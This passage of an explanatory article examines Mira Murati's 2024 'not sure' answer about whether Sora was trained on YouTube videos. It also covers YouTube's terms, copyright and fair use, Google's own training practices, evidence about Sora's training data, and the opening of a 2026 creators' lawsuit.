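# Mira Murati's answer on whether Sora was trained on YouTube videos

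## The interview and how the clip spread

On 13 March 2024 The Wall Street Journal published a video interview with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, about Sora, its unreleased tool for generating video from text. Joanna Stern, the Journal's technology columnist, asked what data OpenAI had used to train Sora. When Stern asked whether the data included YouTube videos, Murati replied, "I'm actually not sure about that." The clip spread on X within a day. YouTube's chief executive alluded to it a few weeks later, and in April 2026 the plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI quoted it.

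People have cited those six words in arguments about what Murati knew, what OpenAI trained Sora on, and whether the company broke the law. These are separate questions. Sora could have been trained on many YouTube videos without Murati knowing, and that training could still turn out to be lawful.

Much of the reaction focused on Murati's seniority. She was OpenAI's chief technology officer and had briefly served as interim chief executive during the leadership crisis of November 2023 (Hetzner, *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern*, 2024). Stern was by then a well-known consumer technology reviewer. She spent 12 years at the Journal and left to start her own media company, according to Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026).

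### Which Sora, and which data

Murati was discussing the Sora model that OpenAI previewed on 15 February 2024 in *Sora*, a web page of sample clips up to a minute long. The only outsiders who could use it then were "red teamers", who test a system for harms, and some artists, designers and filmmakers. OpenAI released the public product on 9 December 2024. It ran on Sora Turbo, which OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) described as a new and much faster version. On 30 September 2025, OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a model that also produced sound, and a social app built around it.

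OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, which was using a lot of scarce computing power when the company wanted to narrow its focus, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app did not close until 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the end date for the API, which let other companies' software use the model.

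Stern's question and Murati's answer were about the February 2024 model. OpenAI may have trained Sora Turbo and Sora 2 on different material, so traces of YouTube in a Sora 2 clip would not show that the earlier model was trained on YouTube videos.

Training data is the material a model learns from, which for Sora is mostly video. Sora is a diffusion model, which starts with something that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps until a video is left. To do this from a written request, it must have learned from existing footage paired with descriptions. On a page published in February, OpenAI explained that it had generated detailed captions for its visual training data so that Sora would follow instructions more faithfully. OpenAI did not say on that page where the footage came from.

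OpenAI did say that the data was either licensed or publicly available. Licensed data is used under an agreement with a rights holder or supplier, such as OpenAI's six-year training data deal with Shutterstock, the stock photo and video company, announced in July 2023. "Publicly available" means that the material can be reached online, whether or not the owner agreed to its use. A film trailer on a studio's YouTube channel is publicly available, for example, but the studio still holds the copyright. Three weeks before the interview, AIwire (2024) had noted that the phrase was ambiguous and warned that OpenAI could face lawsuits if it did not address the problem.

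### Four questions

Before the interview, Stern sent OpenAI written descriptions so that the company could generate clips for her and Murati to discuss. One clip showed a bull in a china shop. In the finished video, Stern wonders aloud whether the model had been trained on *Ferdinand*, the animated film about a bull, or *SpongeBob*, while footage from both plays next to Sora's output. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's CTO Won't Discuss Training Data for AI Video Generator Sora* described the resemblance as hard to miss. Viewers therefore had the comparison in mind when they reached the next part of the video, though Murati may not have been thinking of it during the interview.

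The questions about data start at about 4:24. The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World printed the fullest transcript in *OpenAI's Mira Murati says she is "not sure"* (2024). The transcript has four questions, each with its own answer.

Stern began by asking what data OpenAI had used to train Sora. Murati answered, "publicly available data and licensed data." Stern then asked, "So videos on YouTube?" Murati said she wasn't sure, the answer that made the clip famous. VentureBeat reported that she scrunched up her face as she said it.

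The interviewer then asked about videos from Facebook and Instagram. Murati said that if they were "publicly available to use", "there might be the data", but that she was not sure and not confident about it. Anyone can watch a public Instagram video, but a company may not be allowed to take it and train a model on it. Murati may have said "to use" to acknowledge that difference, or she may just have worded her answer loosely.

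Finally, Stern asked about Shutterstock and mentioned that she knew about its deal with OpenAI. Murati had said she was unsure in response to earlier questions, but this time she said she was "just not going to go into the details of the data", and repeated that the data was publicly available or licensed. After the interview she confirmed that the licensed data included Shutterstock content, and Stern told viewers so in a voice-over.

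Unlike her answer of "not sure," Murati's statement that she was "not going to go into the details" leaves open how much she knew. It is odd that she declined outright to answer the question about Shutterstock, the least awkward name on Stern's list, since the agreement was public and the company was being paid. One explanation is that she had by then decided to stop naming any sources, and Shutterstock happened to come next. If so, her refusal applied to YouTube as well. The later confirmation covered only Shutterstock, and the press accounts of the interview mention no similar follow-up about YouTube.

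### From the Journal to X

Stern seems to have seen at once which part of the interview people would talk about. In her X post promoting it, she told readers to stay for "the non-answers" about YouTube and other video data. On the day of publication, an account called Tsarathustra posted the exchange with a neutral caption, saying only that Sora had learned from publicly available and licensed data. Two days later, *OpenAI faces criticism after CTO's interview on Sora* (Çıtak, 2024) embedded that post and called the interview a PR disaster.

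The comments were mostly unkind. The AI critic Gary Marcus collected several of them in *OpenAI's Lies and Half-Truths*. Dare Obasanjo called the exchange "a master class in how NOT to answer an obvious question", and Jason Kint urged people to watch Murati blink while she talked. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and AI researcher turned activist, posted a video of monkeys stealing hubcaps under the words "when your data is publicly available". The Hindu reported that the clip had gone viral and that users on X were criticizing Murati for seeming confused about what publicly available data meant.

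These reports give no view count for the clip, so it is unclear how many people saw it. Know Your Meme's *OpenAI Refuses To Elaborate On Sources Of Sora Video Data* (2024) lists 5,357 views, but that figure counts visits to the article.

As the exchange spread, reports tended to merge the four questions into one. PetaPixel printed the questions about YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Shutterstock together, followed by "I'm actually not sure about that" as the start of a single reply. The Hindu kept YouTube separate but combined the other three, so Murati appears unsure whether OpenAI had used Shutterstock, a supplier it had a contract with. Windows Report's *Sora is trained on publicly available data, confirms OpenAI's CTO* went furthest. It joined two answers inside one pair of quotation marks, which makes Murati sound caught out by misquoting her as saying in a single reply that she does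 not know and that she will not tell.

Other accounts summarized the interview inaccurately. Know Your Meme reported that Murati refused to comment on YouTube, when she had said she was unsure. Çıtak argued that the Shutterstock confirmation contradicted OpenAI's claim to have used publicly available and licensed data, although Shutterstock's library is the licensed data. Hetzner was more careful, reporting Murati's uncertainty about YouTube separately from her refusal to go into details. Summaries that merge the two make it harder to work out what she knew, because there is little evidence except her wording.

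Some users defended Murati, arguing that anyone who has published something on the internet should be fine with AI companies learning from it. VentureBeat reported that many specialists held a milder view and regarded huge collections of public data as fair game, though usually for research and not commercial products. It also noted that other companies did the same as OpenAI. Meta had confirmed training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and VentureBeat said Google was surely training on YouTube. VentureBeat was concerned about trust because, even if all of this was legal, people who had uploaded personal videos, such as those of birthday parties, did not necessarily know about it.

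The defence addresses whether training on public videos is acceptable, but it doesn't explain Murati's answer. If anything, it makes her hesitation a little stranger, since a company confident that public posts are free to learn from could have said yes to YouTube. But OpenAI was then a defendant in several copyright suits, the largest brought by The New York Times.

### Did she know?

The simplest reading is that Murati did not know, which is what she said about two different sets of platforms. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati doesn't know what data Sora was trained on* acknowledged that a chief technology officer is not necessarily involved in day-to-day development. Research teams assemble video datasets, and an executive can follow a model's progress closely, including what it costs to run, without having read a list of the sites its footage came from.

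YouTube is the most obvious source of training video, and the question was predictable. VentureBeat recalled that The Information had reported in June 2023 that OpenAI secretly used YouTube data to train some of its models. The Decoder found "I'm not sure" unconvincing in a prepared interview from a company facing so many lawsuits over data. Marcus considered ignorance "all but inconceivable" in someone with Murati's job, but her job shows only that she ought to have known, or ought to have found out before the interview, and senior people sometimes fail to do that. He also overstated her answer, saying she had claimed to have "no idea" what specific data OpenAI had used.

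Many commentators thought that Murati knew the answer and would not give it. PetaPixel suggested that she knew exactly what OpenAI did not want to admit. BGR's *YouTube CEO to OpenAI* (2024) described the reason for her evasion as even clearer after YouTube's chief executive had spoken about the use of creators' videos. The pending lawsuits were a plausible motive, and VentureBeat saw no chance that she would have given details because of them. The best evidence in the exchange itself that she was holding back is her answer about Shutterstock, where she declined on camera to confirm something that she confirmed shortly afterwards. But she may have checked with colleagues in between, so this does not prove that she knew when Stern asked.

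Another difficulty with the idea that Murati was hiding a known fact is that she could have declined to answer, as she did two questions later. Claiming to be unsure made her look worse than a refusal would have, and if she knew the answer, it was also a false statement on the record. But people do choose badly under pressure, and the order of her answers (unsure, then hedging, then closed) would also fit someone who took a minute to find the safer response.

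A third reading, between these two, is that Murati knew something but not enough to commit the company to an answer. She may have known that the dataset contained a great deal of video collected from the web and thought it likely that some came from YouTube, without ever having seen a confirmed breakdown. Saying yes would have given the lawyers suing OpenAI an admission, and saying no might have been false, so "not sure" would have been both literally true and convenient. Her answer about Facebook and Instagram, "there might be the data," fits this reading well, because someone who knew the general rule for what went into the dataset but not its specific contents would say that. Of the three readings, this one explains all four answers most easily, but partly because "knew in part" can cover nearly any level of knowledge.

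The video cannot settle which of these positions Murati was in, because someone in any of them could have said the same words. Her blinking and scrunched face do not help, since a person surprised by a question she cannot answer looks much like a person surprised by a question she would rather not answer. Internal company records could settle it, such as the briefing notes for the interview or messages showing whether Murati had ever seen a list of Sora's sources. Even if she was unsure, we cannot infer what was on that list, because she could have been just as unsure about a dataset with no YouTube videos in it.

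Murati's state of mind in March also explains less of OpenAI's silence as time passes. Fortune (2024) reported in early April that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, had started to say that OpenAI was the one to ask, then caught himself: "I guess they were asked." OpenAI had had eight weeks to look up the answer when its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, was interviewed in May. The interviewer invited him to clear up "once and for all" whether the company had trained Sora on YouTube data, and he too failed to answer, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Again Refuses to Say if It Used Your Content* (2024).

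## YouTube's response and what "publicly available" leaves out

Mohan's half-finished sentence about OpenAI came from an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg Originals on 4 April 2024, in his first public remarks on Sora's training data. He told Chang he had no firsthand knowledge of whether OpenAI had used YouTube videos to refine Sora, according to The Star's *YouTube says OpenAI training Sora with its videos would break the rules* (2024), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He said that doing so would be a "clear violation" of YouTube's terms of use. Mohan was explaining a rule, so the interview is not evidence that OpenAI took anything from YouTube.

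MediaPost's *YouTube CEO Warns OpenAI Against Using Its Data* quotes YouTube's CEO as saying that others may scrape a video's title, the channel name and the creator's name, because that is how videos appear in other search engines. Transcripts and "video bits", he says, are off limits. The question was about a video generator, but The Wall Street Journal had reported that same week that OpenAI had discussed training its next language model on transcripts of YouTube videos.

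OpenAI did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. A YouTube spokesperson repeated that YouTube bans unauthorized scraping and downloading but did not elaborate on Mohan's comments, according to Confino's *OpenAI could be in a ‘clear violation’ of YouTube’s terms of service* (2024).

### What the terms forbid, and who holds which rights

YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023), the version in force when Mohan spoke, doesn't mention AI or training. His claim of a "clear violation" rests on more general bans. Users may not download or reproduce a video unless the service expressly authorizes it or YouTube and, where applicable, the rights holders give written permission. Users also may not access the site with robots or scrapers, except for public search engines that follow YouTube's robots.txt, the file that lists what automated programs may fetch. The terms also forbid users to circumvent features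 that restrict copying, and they allow viewing only for personal, non-commercial purposes.

The terms do not include Mohan's list of titles and names, which looks like his own interpretation of the search engine exemption. That exemption would not cover a company collecting footage to train a model. A copy of the terms saved in April 2021 has the same wording for these bans, so YouTube did not write them in response to Sora.

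The uploader keeps ownership of the video but gives YouTube a broad, free licence to copy it, distribute it and make new works from it, in connection with the service and the business of YouTube and its affiliates. YouTube can pass that licence on to others. Viewers may use the video through YouTube features such as playback and embedding, but they get no right to use it "independent of the Service". Other people may also own parts of the video, such as a song or film clip, which the uploader needs permission or another legal right to include.

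If a company copied YouTube videos in bulk, YouTube could therefore sue for breach of contract, and the uploaders could sue for copyright infringement. YouTube could not easily bring the copyright claim itself, because its licence is non-exclusive and US law generally lets only owners and exclusive licensees sue for infringement. Although Mohan talked about what creators expect, the violation he named was a breach of YouTube's own contract.

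### One video, four questions

Suppose a baker films herself icing a wedding cake, with no music, and posts the video publicly on YouTube.

Anyone can watch the video, even without a Google account, so in this sense OpenAI's phrase "publicly available" is accurate.

If a baker posts a video on YouTube, the site's terms prohibit OpenAI from downloading it without permission. The baker's consent would not be enough, because the terms also require permission from YouTube. But if she sent OpenAI the original file from her camera, the ban would not apply, because the terms govern the use of YouTube, not the footage itself.

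Copying it for training could infringe her copyright, because training involves making copies, which normally only the owner may do or allow. A company in the United States would probably argue that its copying was fair use, a doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. When judging purpose, they ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it does something new with the work and doesn't just substitute for it.

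The cake video is partly factual, which helps OpenAI a little, but the company would probably have copied all of it, which helps the baker. OpenAI could argue that the model learned how icing moves and does not replay her video. The baker could answer that people will now generate cake videos instead of watching or licensing hers. It is hard to predict how much weight a court would give that kind of competition, and judges are still deciding how fair use applies to AI. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a hearing about song lyrics on 30 October 2026, a federal judge in California called the fair use arguments of Anthropic, another AI company, "slippery".

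Fair use is a defense only to a copyright claim, so a company that wins on it may still have broken YouTube's terms. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed YouTube videos to train GPT-4. According to Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio*, the company considered this fair use although it went against YouTube's terms. If that is right, people at OpenAI were already treating copyright and YouTube's terms as separate problems.

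Whether the company bypassed a technical barrier to get a video depends on how its software obtained the file, which the video's page doesn't show. A site can let everyone stream a video and still use technical measures to stop them from saving it. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers bypassing measures that control access to copyrighted works. Apple, sued by creators, argued that the YouTube videos it used for training were never locked down (Chawake, *Apple's defense in AI lawsuit*, 2026). That argument relies on the videos being public to show that there was no barrier to bypass. The dispute continues, because in October 2026 judges let creators' suits go ahead against both Apple (MediaPost, *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping*, 2026) and TikTok's owner, ByteDance (Law360, *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*).

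A download can violate YouTube's terms without infringing copyright. If the baker had uploaded a 1920s newsreel whose US copyright has expired, for example, YouTube's terms would still forbid downloading it.

"Publicly available" describes only who can watch a video. Licensed data, OpenAI's other category, would also deal with copyright, provided the licensor was entitled to grant the licence. But Murati described the data as "publicly available or licensed", and OpenAI had no licence for anything that was only publicly available. For that material, her phrase leaves open whether OpenAI followed the site's terms, whether the copying was fair use and whether OpenAI bypassed any barrier.

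### Google's own use of YouTube

Google owns YouTube and makes AI models that compete with OpenAI's. Mohan also told Chang that "some portion of that YouTube corpus" may be used for models like Gemini, Google's main AI model, and that Google first checks that this use fits the terms or the contract each creator has signed. He said some creators have individual licensing deals.

Within two days, The New York Times reported that Google had also transcribed YouTube videos to train its models, potentially violating creators' copyrights. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google reportedly used transcriptions of YouTube videos* (2024), the newspaper's sources said some people at Google knew what OpenAI was doing but took no action because Google was using YouTube videos itself. 9to5Google's *OpenAI used YouTube videos to train GPT-4 against platform rules* says the worry was that going after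 OpenAI would cause a backlash, with people asking about Google too.

Google replied that it trains only on videos from creators who have agreed to it. Its spokesperson, Matt Bryant, said the company was unaware of any such use by OpenAI. That could be true even if some employees knew, since the company's spokespeople may not have been told. The claim about Google's motive comes from unnamed sources and concerns transcripts for GPT-4, so it is only indirect evidence about how Google would treat Sora. The claim is still plausible, and Google had a commercial reason to care who used the videos. The AI entrepreneur Igor Jablokov told Confino, "Google wants that data for its own models."

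The Times also reported that in June 2023 Google asked a team to broaden the wording of its privacy policy to cover more training on publicly available content, including Google Docs and Sheets. Google said it made the change for clarity and did not start training on new types of data because of it.

Google and OpenAI may well have copied videos in similar ways, but Google had a licence from every uploader, and YouTube's terms of service name Google LLC as the company that provides YouTube. As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI had only the rights of a viewer. It is less clear what Google meant when it said creators had "agreed". If it meant that they had accepted the terms of service, then everyone who uploads a video has agreed, including people who have never thought about AI.

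Google has since defended a similar position in court. Independent musicians sued it in March 2026, alleging that it had trained its music generator, Lyria 3, on recordings taken from YouTube without permission. On 8 June Google asked a federal court in Illinois to dismiss the case, arguing that the musicians had licensed their music to YouTube and its affiliates when they uploaded it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. The motion relies on the upload terms and not on fair use, as Complete Music Update's *Google says any music uploaded to YouTube is fair game* pointed out. Google also called it an "unsupported hypothesis" that it had trained on these musicians' particular works. It claimed the right to train on uploads without confirming whose it had used, somewhat like OpenAI's reticence about Sora. No ruling on the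 motion has been reported yet.

Google's argument is weakest on the scope of the licence. The licence covers uses "in connection with" YouTube's business and that of its affiliates, and YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, has many businesses. Read literally, it could cover building a music or video generator. But a musician who uploaded a song years ago could reasonably say she agreed only to let YouTube play it, promote it and put adverts on it.

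The Decoder's *YouTube CEO's warning to OpenAI over Sora training data could backfire spectacularly* also suggested that Google's opponents could quote Mohan against it in lawsuits over material it took from elsewhere on the web. In those suits, Google argues that scraping for AI training is fair use because it is transformative. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because Google can consistently argue that training is fair use under copyright law and that downloading from YouTube breaches YouTube's contract. Mohan's words would be more damaging if Google had itself scraped sites whose terms forbade it, because it would then be asking OpenAI to respect the kind of rule it had ignored.

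### What YouTube has done since

In September 2024, YouTube wrote in *Our commitment to responsible AI development* that it used uploads to improve products across YouTube and Google, including through AI, "consistent with the terms that creators agree to". Its examples were fairly ordinary, such as recommendations and automatic dubbing.

That December, YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow other companies to train on their videos. It is off by default. Creators could choose from 18 companies, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024), and The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train* reports that OpenAI was one of them.

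According to YouTube's help page *Your content & third-party training*, a creator can allow training by companies she picks from the list or by all third parties, including ones not on the list. YouTube may then share her videos with a company if every other rights holder has also agreed. YouTube does not arrange payment and warns that it cannot ultimately control what the company does with the videos. She can change her choice at any time, but the public record of it may take up to seven days to update.

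Google runs a free lookup service that lets anyone check, without logging in, whether a video is open to third-party training. YouTube's setting for third-party training came too late for the model Murati was discussing, but it existed well before Sora 2 came out. By then, OpenAI had an official way to request YouTube videos and check which ones it could have, though this doesn't show whether it did either.

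Creators cannot opt out of training by Google itself, as TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google's AI 'Responsibly'* noted. In June 2025 CNBC reported that Google was training Gemini and its video generator, Veo 3, on YouTube videos. Google said that it used only a subset of YouTube's 20 billion videos and honoured its agreements with creators and media companies, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Confirms Google's Use Of Platform Videos For AI Training*. It did not give the size of the subset, and even a small share of 20 billion could be a very large number of videos. Several leading creators told CNBC that they hadn't known Google could train on their work, which makes it hard to treat their acceptance of the terms as informed consent.

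YouTube now lets people record their face and voice to make an AI avatar for their videos. By August 2026 it was promising not to train its generative models on those recordings, except to address abuse or harm, but it has made no similar promise about ordinary uploads.

There is no public record of YouTube enforcing its terms against OpenAI over Sora. No lawsuit or announced penalty by Google appears in press coverage up to the autumn of 2026, and creators, rather than Google, sued Apple and ByteDance. Google may have complained privately. It may also have lacked proof, since OpenAI would not say what it had used, or it may have wanted to avoid a dispute that would expose its own training data.

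Under YouTube's terms, a delay in responding to a breach does not waive the company's rights, so its inaction is not permission. But the terms also require each side to bring any legal claim within one year after it arises. If OpenAI copied YouTube videos for the version of Sora it previewed in February 2024, YouTube has probably missed that deadline, unless a court held that the year began only when YouTube found out about the copying.

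## What is known about Sora's training data

OpenAI has not published a list of the videos it trained Sora on. Outsiders have had to rely on the company's general descriptions, reporting about an earlier model, clips that Sora produced, and the public datasets that video researchers share. Only part of this evidence concerns the February 2024 model that Stern asked Murati about.

### What OpenAI has published

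OpenAI's technical report *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), released with the February preview, describes the method in some detail. Earlier video generators usually learned from clips that researchers had cropped and trimmed to one size, such as four seconds at 256 by 256 pixels, but OpenAI trained Sora on videos and still images at their original shape and length. The report doesn't name a source for the footage either.

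The method still gives a few hints. OpenAI had its own model to write the captions, so it did not need videos with good descriptions and could have used almost any footage. Sora could also produce vertical video, which it presumably learned from vertical videos. These are common on social media, though stock libraries sell them too. Tim Brooks, then Sora's co-lead, told an AI hackathon in April 2024, "You want to use all the data in its native format that exists", according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI won’t say whose content trained its video tool*. He was talking about format, but "all the data" suggests that the team was not selective about sources.

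In May 2024, Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary asked Brad Lightcap on stage about YouTube, and his answer added almost nothing to what was known. He talked about building a "content ID system for AI" that would let creators see who was training on their work and opt in or out. He said the problem was hard and that OpenAI might have the answers "by 2026". PetaPixel took the evasion as a sign that the answer was yes. That inference has some merit, because a truthful no would have easily ended the matter. But Lightcap could have safely said no only if someone had checked the whole dataset for YouTube footage, including copies from other sites, and that may not have been possible.

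OpenAI made its most specific statement about the training data on 9 December 2024, when it released Sora to the public. The *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the model's risks and safeguards, says the publicly available data came mostly from "industry-standard machine learning datasets and web crawls". Partners such as Shutterstock Pond5, a stock footage marketplace, supplied data that was not public. OpenAI also commissioned some datasets and used feedback from employees, testers and the people it hires to train its models.

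OpenAI later listed the same two categories Murati had named, and said it had collected some of the public material through web crawls. A web crawl is an automated process that visits websites and saves what it finds. It could have reached YouTube, other sites with copies of YouTube videos, or neither.

OpenAI published the card with Sora Turbo, but called the model "Sora" in it and referred back to the February technical report. The card's description of the training data probably fits both models in outline, but OpenAI could have added or removed data in the almost ten months between the report and the card.

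OpenAI disclosed less about Sora 2's training data. The *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the sources in one general sentence, which lists information publicly available on the internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Unlike the earlier description, it does not mention datasets or crawls, and it adds users as a source. If OpenAI trains on what users upload, the training data could also include clips saved from YouTube.

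OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood may have revealed more than the card did when she told The Washington Post in September 2025 that the company trains on publicly available data "consistent with fair use". A company with permission would not need that defence, so her statement comes close to acknowledging that OpenAI copied some material without permission. However, she was talking about OpenAI's training in general and didn't mention any website.

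### The million hours for GPT-4

The best evidence that OpenAI collected YouTube videos in bulk is its transcription project for GPT-4, a language model. *How Tech Giants Cut Corners to Harvest Data for AI* (Metz et al., 2024), a New York Times investigation, traces the project to late 2021, when OpenAI was running out of good English text. OpenAI researchers built a speech recognition tool called Whisper and transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos.

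Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped collect the videos, according to two of the newspaper's sources. Employees were relying on fair use but knew the legality was unclear, the sources said.

Fortune (2024) described this as scraping over a million hours of user-generated content, which does not establish that Sora was trained on it. The Times's account does not mention Sora, which had to learn from moving pictures, while GPT-4 learned from transcripts. Whisper needs only sound, so a team collecting material for it could have saved the audio without the pictures, which take up far more storage. The collection would then have been of little use for training Sora.

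The episode makes it more likely that OpenAI later used YouTube footage. The company knew how to collect from the site on a huge scale, its president was willing to help, and the legal argument its employees relied on would apply to pictures as much as to sound. It would be a little surprising if OpenAI had then avoided YouTube when training a video model.

OpenAI may have become more cautious, though, as it faced copyright suits in 2023. It also told the Times that each of its models "has a unique data set". If so, we can't assume that Sora was trained on any of GPT-4's data.

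### Tests on finished clips

Output tests are used to infer a model's training data from what it produces. The Washington Post used Sora to make hundreds of clips for an article it published in September 2025. Its reporters used the public version, which could then produce up to 20 seconds of silent video, so their results apply to the product OpenAI launched in December 2024, not the model Murati was discussing.

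In dozens of tests, Sora closely imitated Netflix shows such as *Wednesday*, video games such as *Minecraft*, cartoon characters and the animated logos of Hollywood studios, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *Is OpenAI's Video-Generating Tool 'Sora' Scraping Unauthorized YouTube Clips?*. Most of the prompts were simple, such as "universal studios intro". Sora could also produce the logos or watermarks of the National Basketball Association, TikTok and the streaming platform Twitch.

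Joanna Materzynska, a doctoral researcher at MIT who has studied AI datasets, told the Post, "The model is mimicking the training data. There's no magic." That is a fair inference for something as specific as a studio's logo, which a model is unlikely to invent from a three-word request. Netflix and Twitch told the newspaper they had no content partnership with OpenAI for training, so a direct licence does not explain those resemblances.

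It is much harder to identify the website the training material came from than the work it shows. Netflix posts trailers for *Wednesday* on YouTube, but fans also cut scenes into TikTok videos, and entertainment sites publish clips and stills. OpenAI trained Sora on images as well as videos, so the model could have learned some of a character's appearance from images alone. Any mixture of these sources could lead to the same clip. The Post similarly cautioned that people upload all kinds of content to video and social platforms, often without the copyright holder's consent.

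Watermarks are better clues, though limited ones. TikTok adds its logo to videos that people save from the app, so a TikTok watermark in Sora's output suggests that the training data included videos that had passed through TikTok. The logo stays on a video when someone posts it elsewhere, including on YouTube, so it doesn't show where the video was collected. Ordinary YouTube videos have no such watermark, so a model could learn from many of them without reproducing anything that identifies the site.

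TechCrunch tested Sora with games and streamers around its public launch, and Windows Central's *Was Sora AI trained using YouTube and gaming content?* (2024) reported on the tests. They have the same problem, because people who stream games on Twitch often post the recordings on YouTube.

Marques Brownlee, a technology reviewer with a very large YouTube channel, noticed that a clip Sora made for his review included a plant that looked like the one in his own videos. This would be more direct evidence of training on YouTube than a Netflix character is, since Brownlee publishes mainly there. But many houseplants look alike, and with so many people making clips, somebody was likely to find a familiar object in one of them.

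OpenAI's technical report on the February model included clips of *Minecraft*, which OpenAI said it could produce just by mentioning the game in a caption. These clips are the clearest evidence from the model's output about its training data, which almost certainly included footage of the game. They don't show where the footage came from, because YouTube and Twitch both have an enormous amount of it and anyone who owns the game can record more.

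Sora's failure to imitate something is even weaker evidence about its training data. OpenAI used a customized version of GPT to spot third-party content in requests and finished videos, so the product might block a clip that the model was able to make. 404 Media reported that OpenAI at first let Sora 2 users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out, then quickly switched to requiring the owner's permission. The switch changed what users could make, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had changed the training data.

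The Post mostly tested famous material, which is most likely to exist in many copies. A better test would compare videos that exist only on YouTube with similar videos made after OpenAI had finished training the model. If Sora reproduced odd details from only the older videos, chance and re-uploads would be poor explanations.

### From standard datasets to YouTube

The phrase "industry-standard machine learning datasets" is another reason to suspect that Sora was trained on YouTube videos, because video researchers have relied on the site for years. Many of their large datasets list the addresses of online videos and each clip's start and end times, but do not contain the videos. Anyone training on the footage has to get it from YouTube or from someone who already has a copy.

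Four of these collections are plausible candidates for Sora's training data. *HowTo100M* (Miech, Zhukov and colleagues, 2019) paired clips from narrated instructional videos with the words spoken in them. *Advancing High-Resolution Video-Language Representation with Large-Scale Video Transcriptions* (Xue, Hang and colleagues, 2021) introduced HD-VILA-100M, which was meant to offer sharper and more varied footage. It started from a list of 14 million YouTube videos, partly from popular channels such as BBC Earth, and kept the 3.3 million that had subtitles and were in high definition.

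The two later collections suit video generation better, because their captions describe what is on screen. *Swap Attention in Spatiotemporal Diffusions for Text-to-Video Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes HD-VG-130M, a collection of YouTube videos split into single scenes and captioned by an image model. *Panda-70M* (Chen, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of videos taken from HD-VILA-100M and cut up again, with competing captions written by several models. Most of the Panda-70M researchers worked at Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

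| Dataset | Date of paper or release | Clips | Source videos | Hours | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowTo100M | June 2019 | 136 million | 1.22 million | 134,500 | 240p |
| HD-VILA-100M | November 2021 | 103 million | 3.3 million | 371,500 | 720p |
| HD-VG-130M | January 2024 | 130 million | – | – | 720p |
| Panda-70M | 29 February 2024 | 70.8 million | 3.8 million | 166,800 | 720p |

Adding these figures would count some videos twice, since Panda-70M reuses footage from HD-VILA-100M. Chen and colleagues also report taking more videos from HD-VILA-100M than Xue and colleagues say it contains, so either one number is wrong or the two teams counted differently.

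Half the datasets on the list came out too late, or almost too late, to have been used to train the Sora model that OpenAI previewed on 15 February 2024. The Panda-70M paper is dated two weeks after the preview, so the dataset cannot have been part of that model's training data unless OpenAI had an early copy from Snap, and there is no evidence that it did. HD-VG-130M came out only a few weeks before the preview, which left very little time to download the videos, caption them and train a large model. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had researchers on that project, so OpenAI could conceivably have had earlier access, but this is speculation. Either dataset could have been used to train Sora Turbo.

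OpenAI could have made a dataset much like Panda-70M without waiting for Snap. The videos behind Panda-70M had been listed in HD-VILA-100M since 2021, and OpenAI had its own captioning model.

The low resolution of HowTo100M is also a weak objection. 240p footage would be poor material for teaching Sora to produce 1080p video, but the dataset provides links, and a company can download a sharper version if YouTube has one. The shape of the video is a stronger objection, because Wang and colleagues collected widescreen footage, so OpenAI must have found the vertical videos it used to train Sora somewhere else.

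A larger gap in the inference is that OpenAI named no dataset. It also trained Sora on images, so some of the "industry-standard" collections may have contained only pictures. Other video datasets were in common use, such as WebVid-10M, which holds 10 million captioned clips of stock footage. Several teams had already trained video generators on it.

The case that Sora was trained on YouTube videos is stronger when it does not depend on these four. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh et al., 2024) traced the origins of 104 public video datasets from 2009 to 2024 and found that 71% of the video data came from YouTube. Materzynska was a co-author, and this appears to be the study the Post cited. If OpenAI drew widely on public video datasets, it would have had to make an effort to avoid YouTube.

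The Post reported that more than 70% of public video datasets contained YouTube content, but Longpre and colleagues measured YouTube's share of the total hours of video, which a few huge collections can dominate. The 104 datasets total 1.13 million hours, so one the size of HD-VILA-100M would make up about a third. The researchers also counted a dataset again when someone had relabelled the same videos for a new task, which could raise YouTube's share if people reuse YouTube videos more than other videos. They studied public datasets, and a company with money and its own crawlers may choose different data.

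Even if OpenAI used only well-known public datasets, it may not have had permission to train a commercial product on the videos. About a third of the video datasets had licences limiting them to non-commercial or academic use. Longpre and colleagues traced the footage to its source sites and found that 99% of the hours carried some restriction there.

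## The answer in court and in the debate over disclosure

On 3 April 2026 three YouTube creators sued OpenAI in a federal court in California, accusing it of bypassing YouTube's technical protections to download millions of videos for Sora. Ted Entertainment runs the channel h3h3 Productions, and the other two, Matt Fisher and Golfholics, make golf videos. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States whose YouTube videos OpenAI accessed.

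### What the plaintiffs did with Murati's answer

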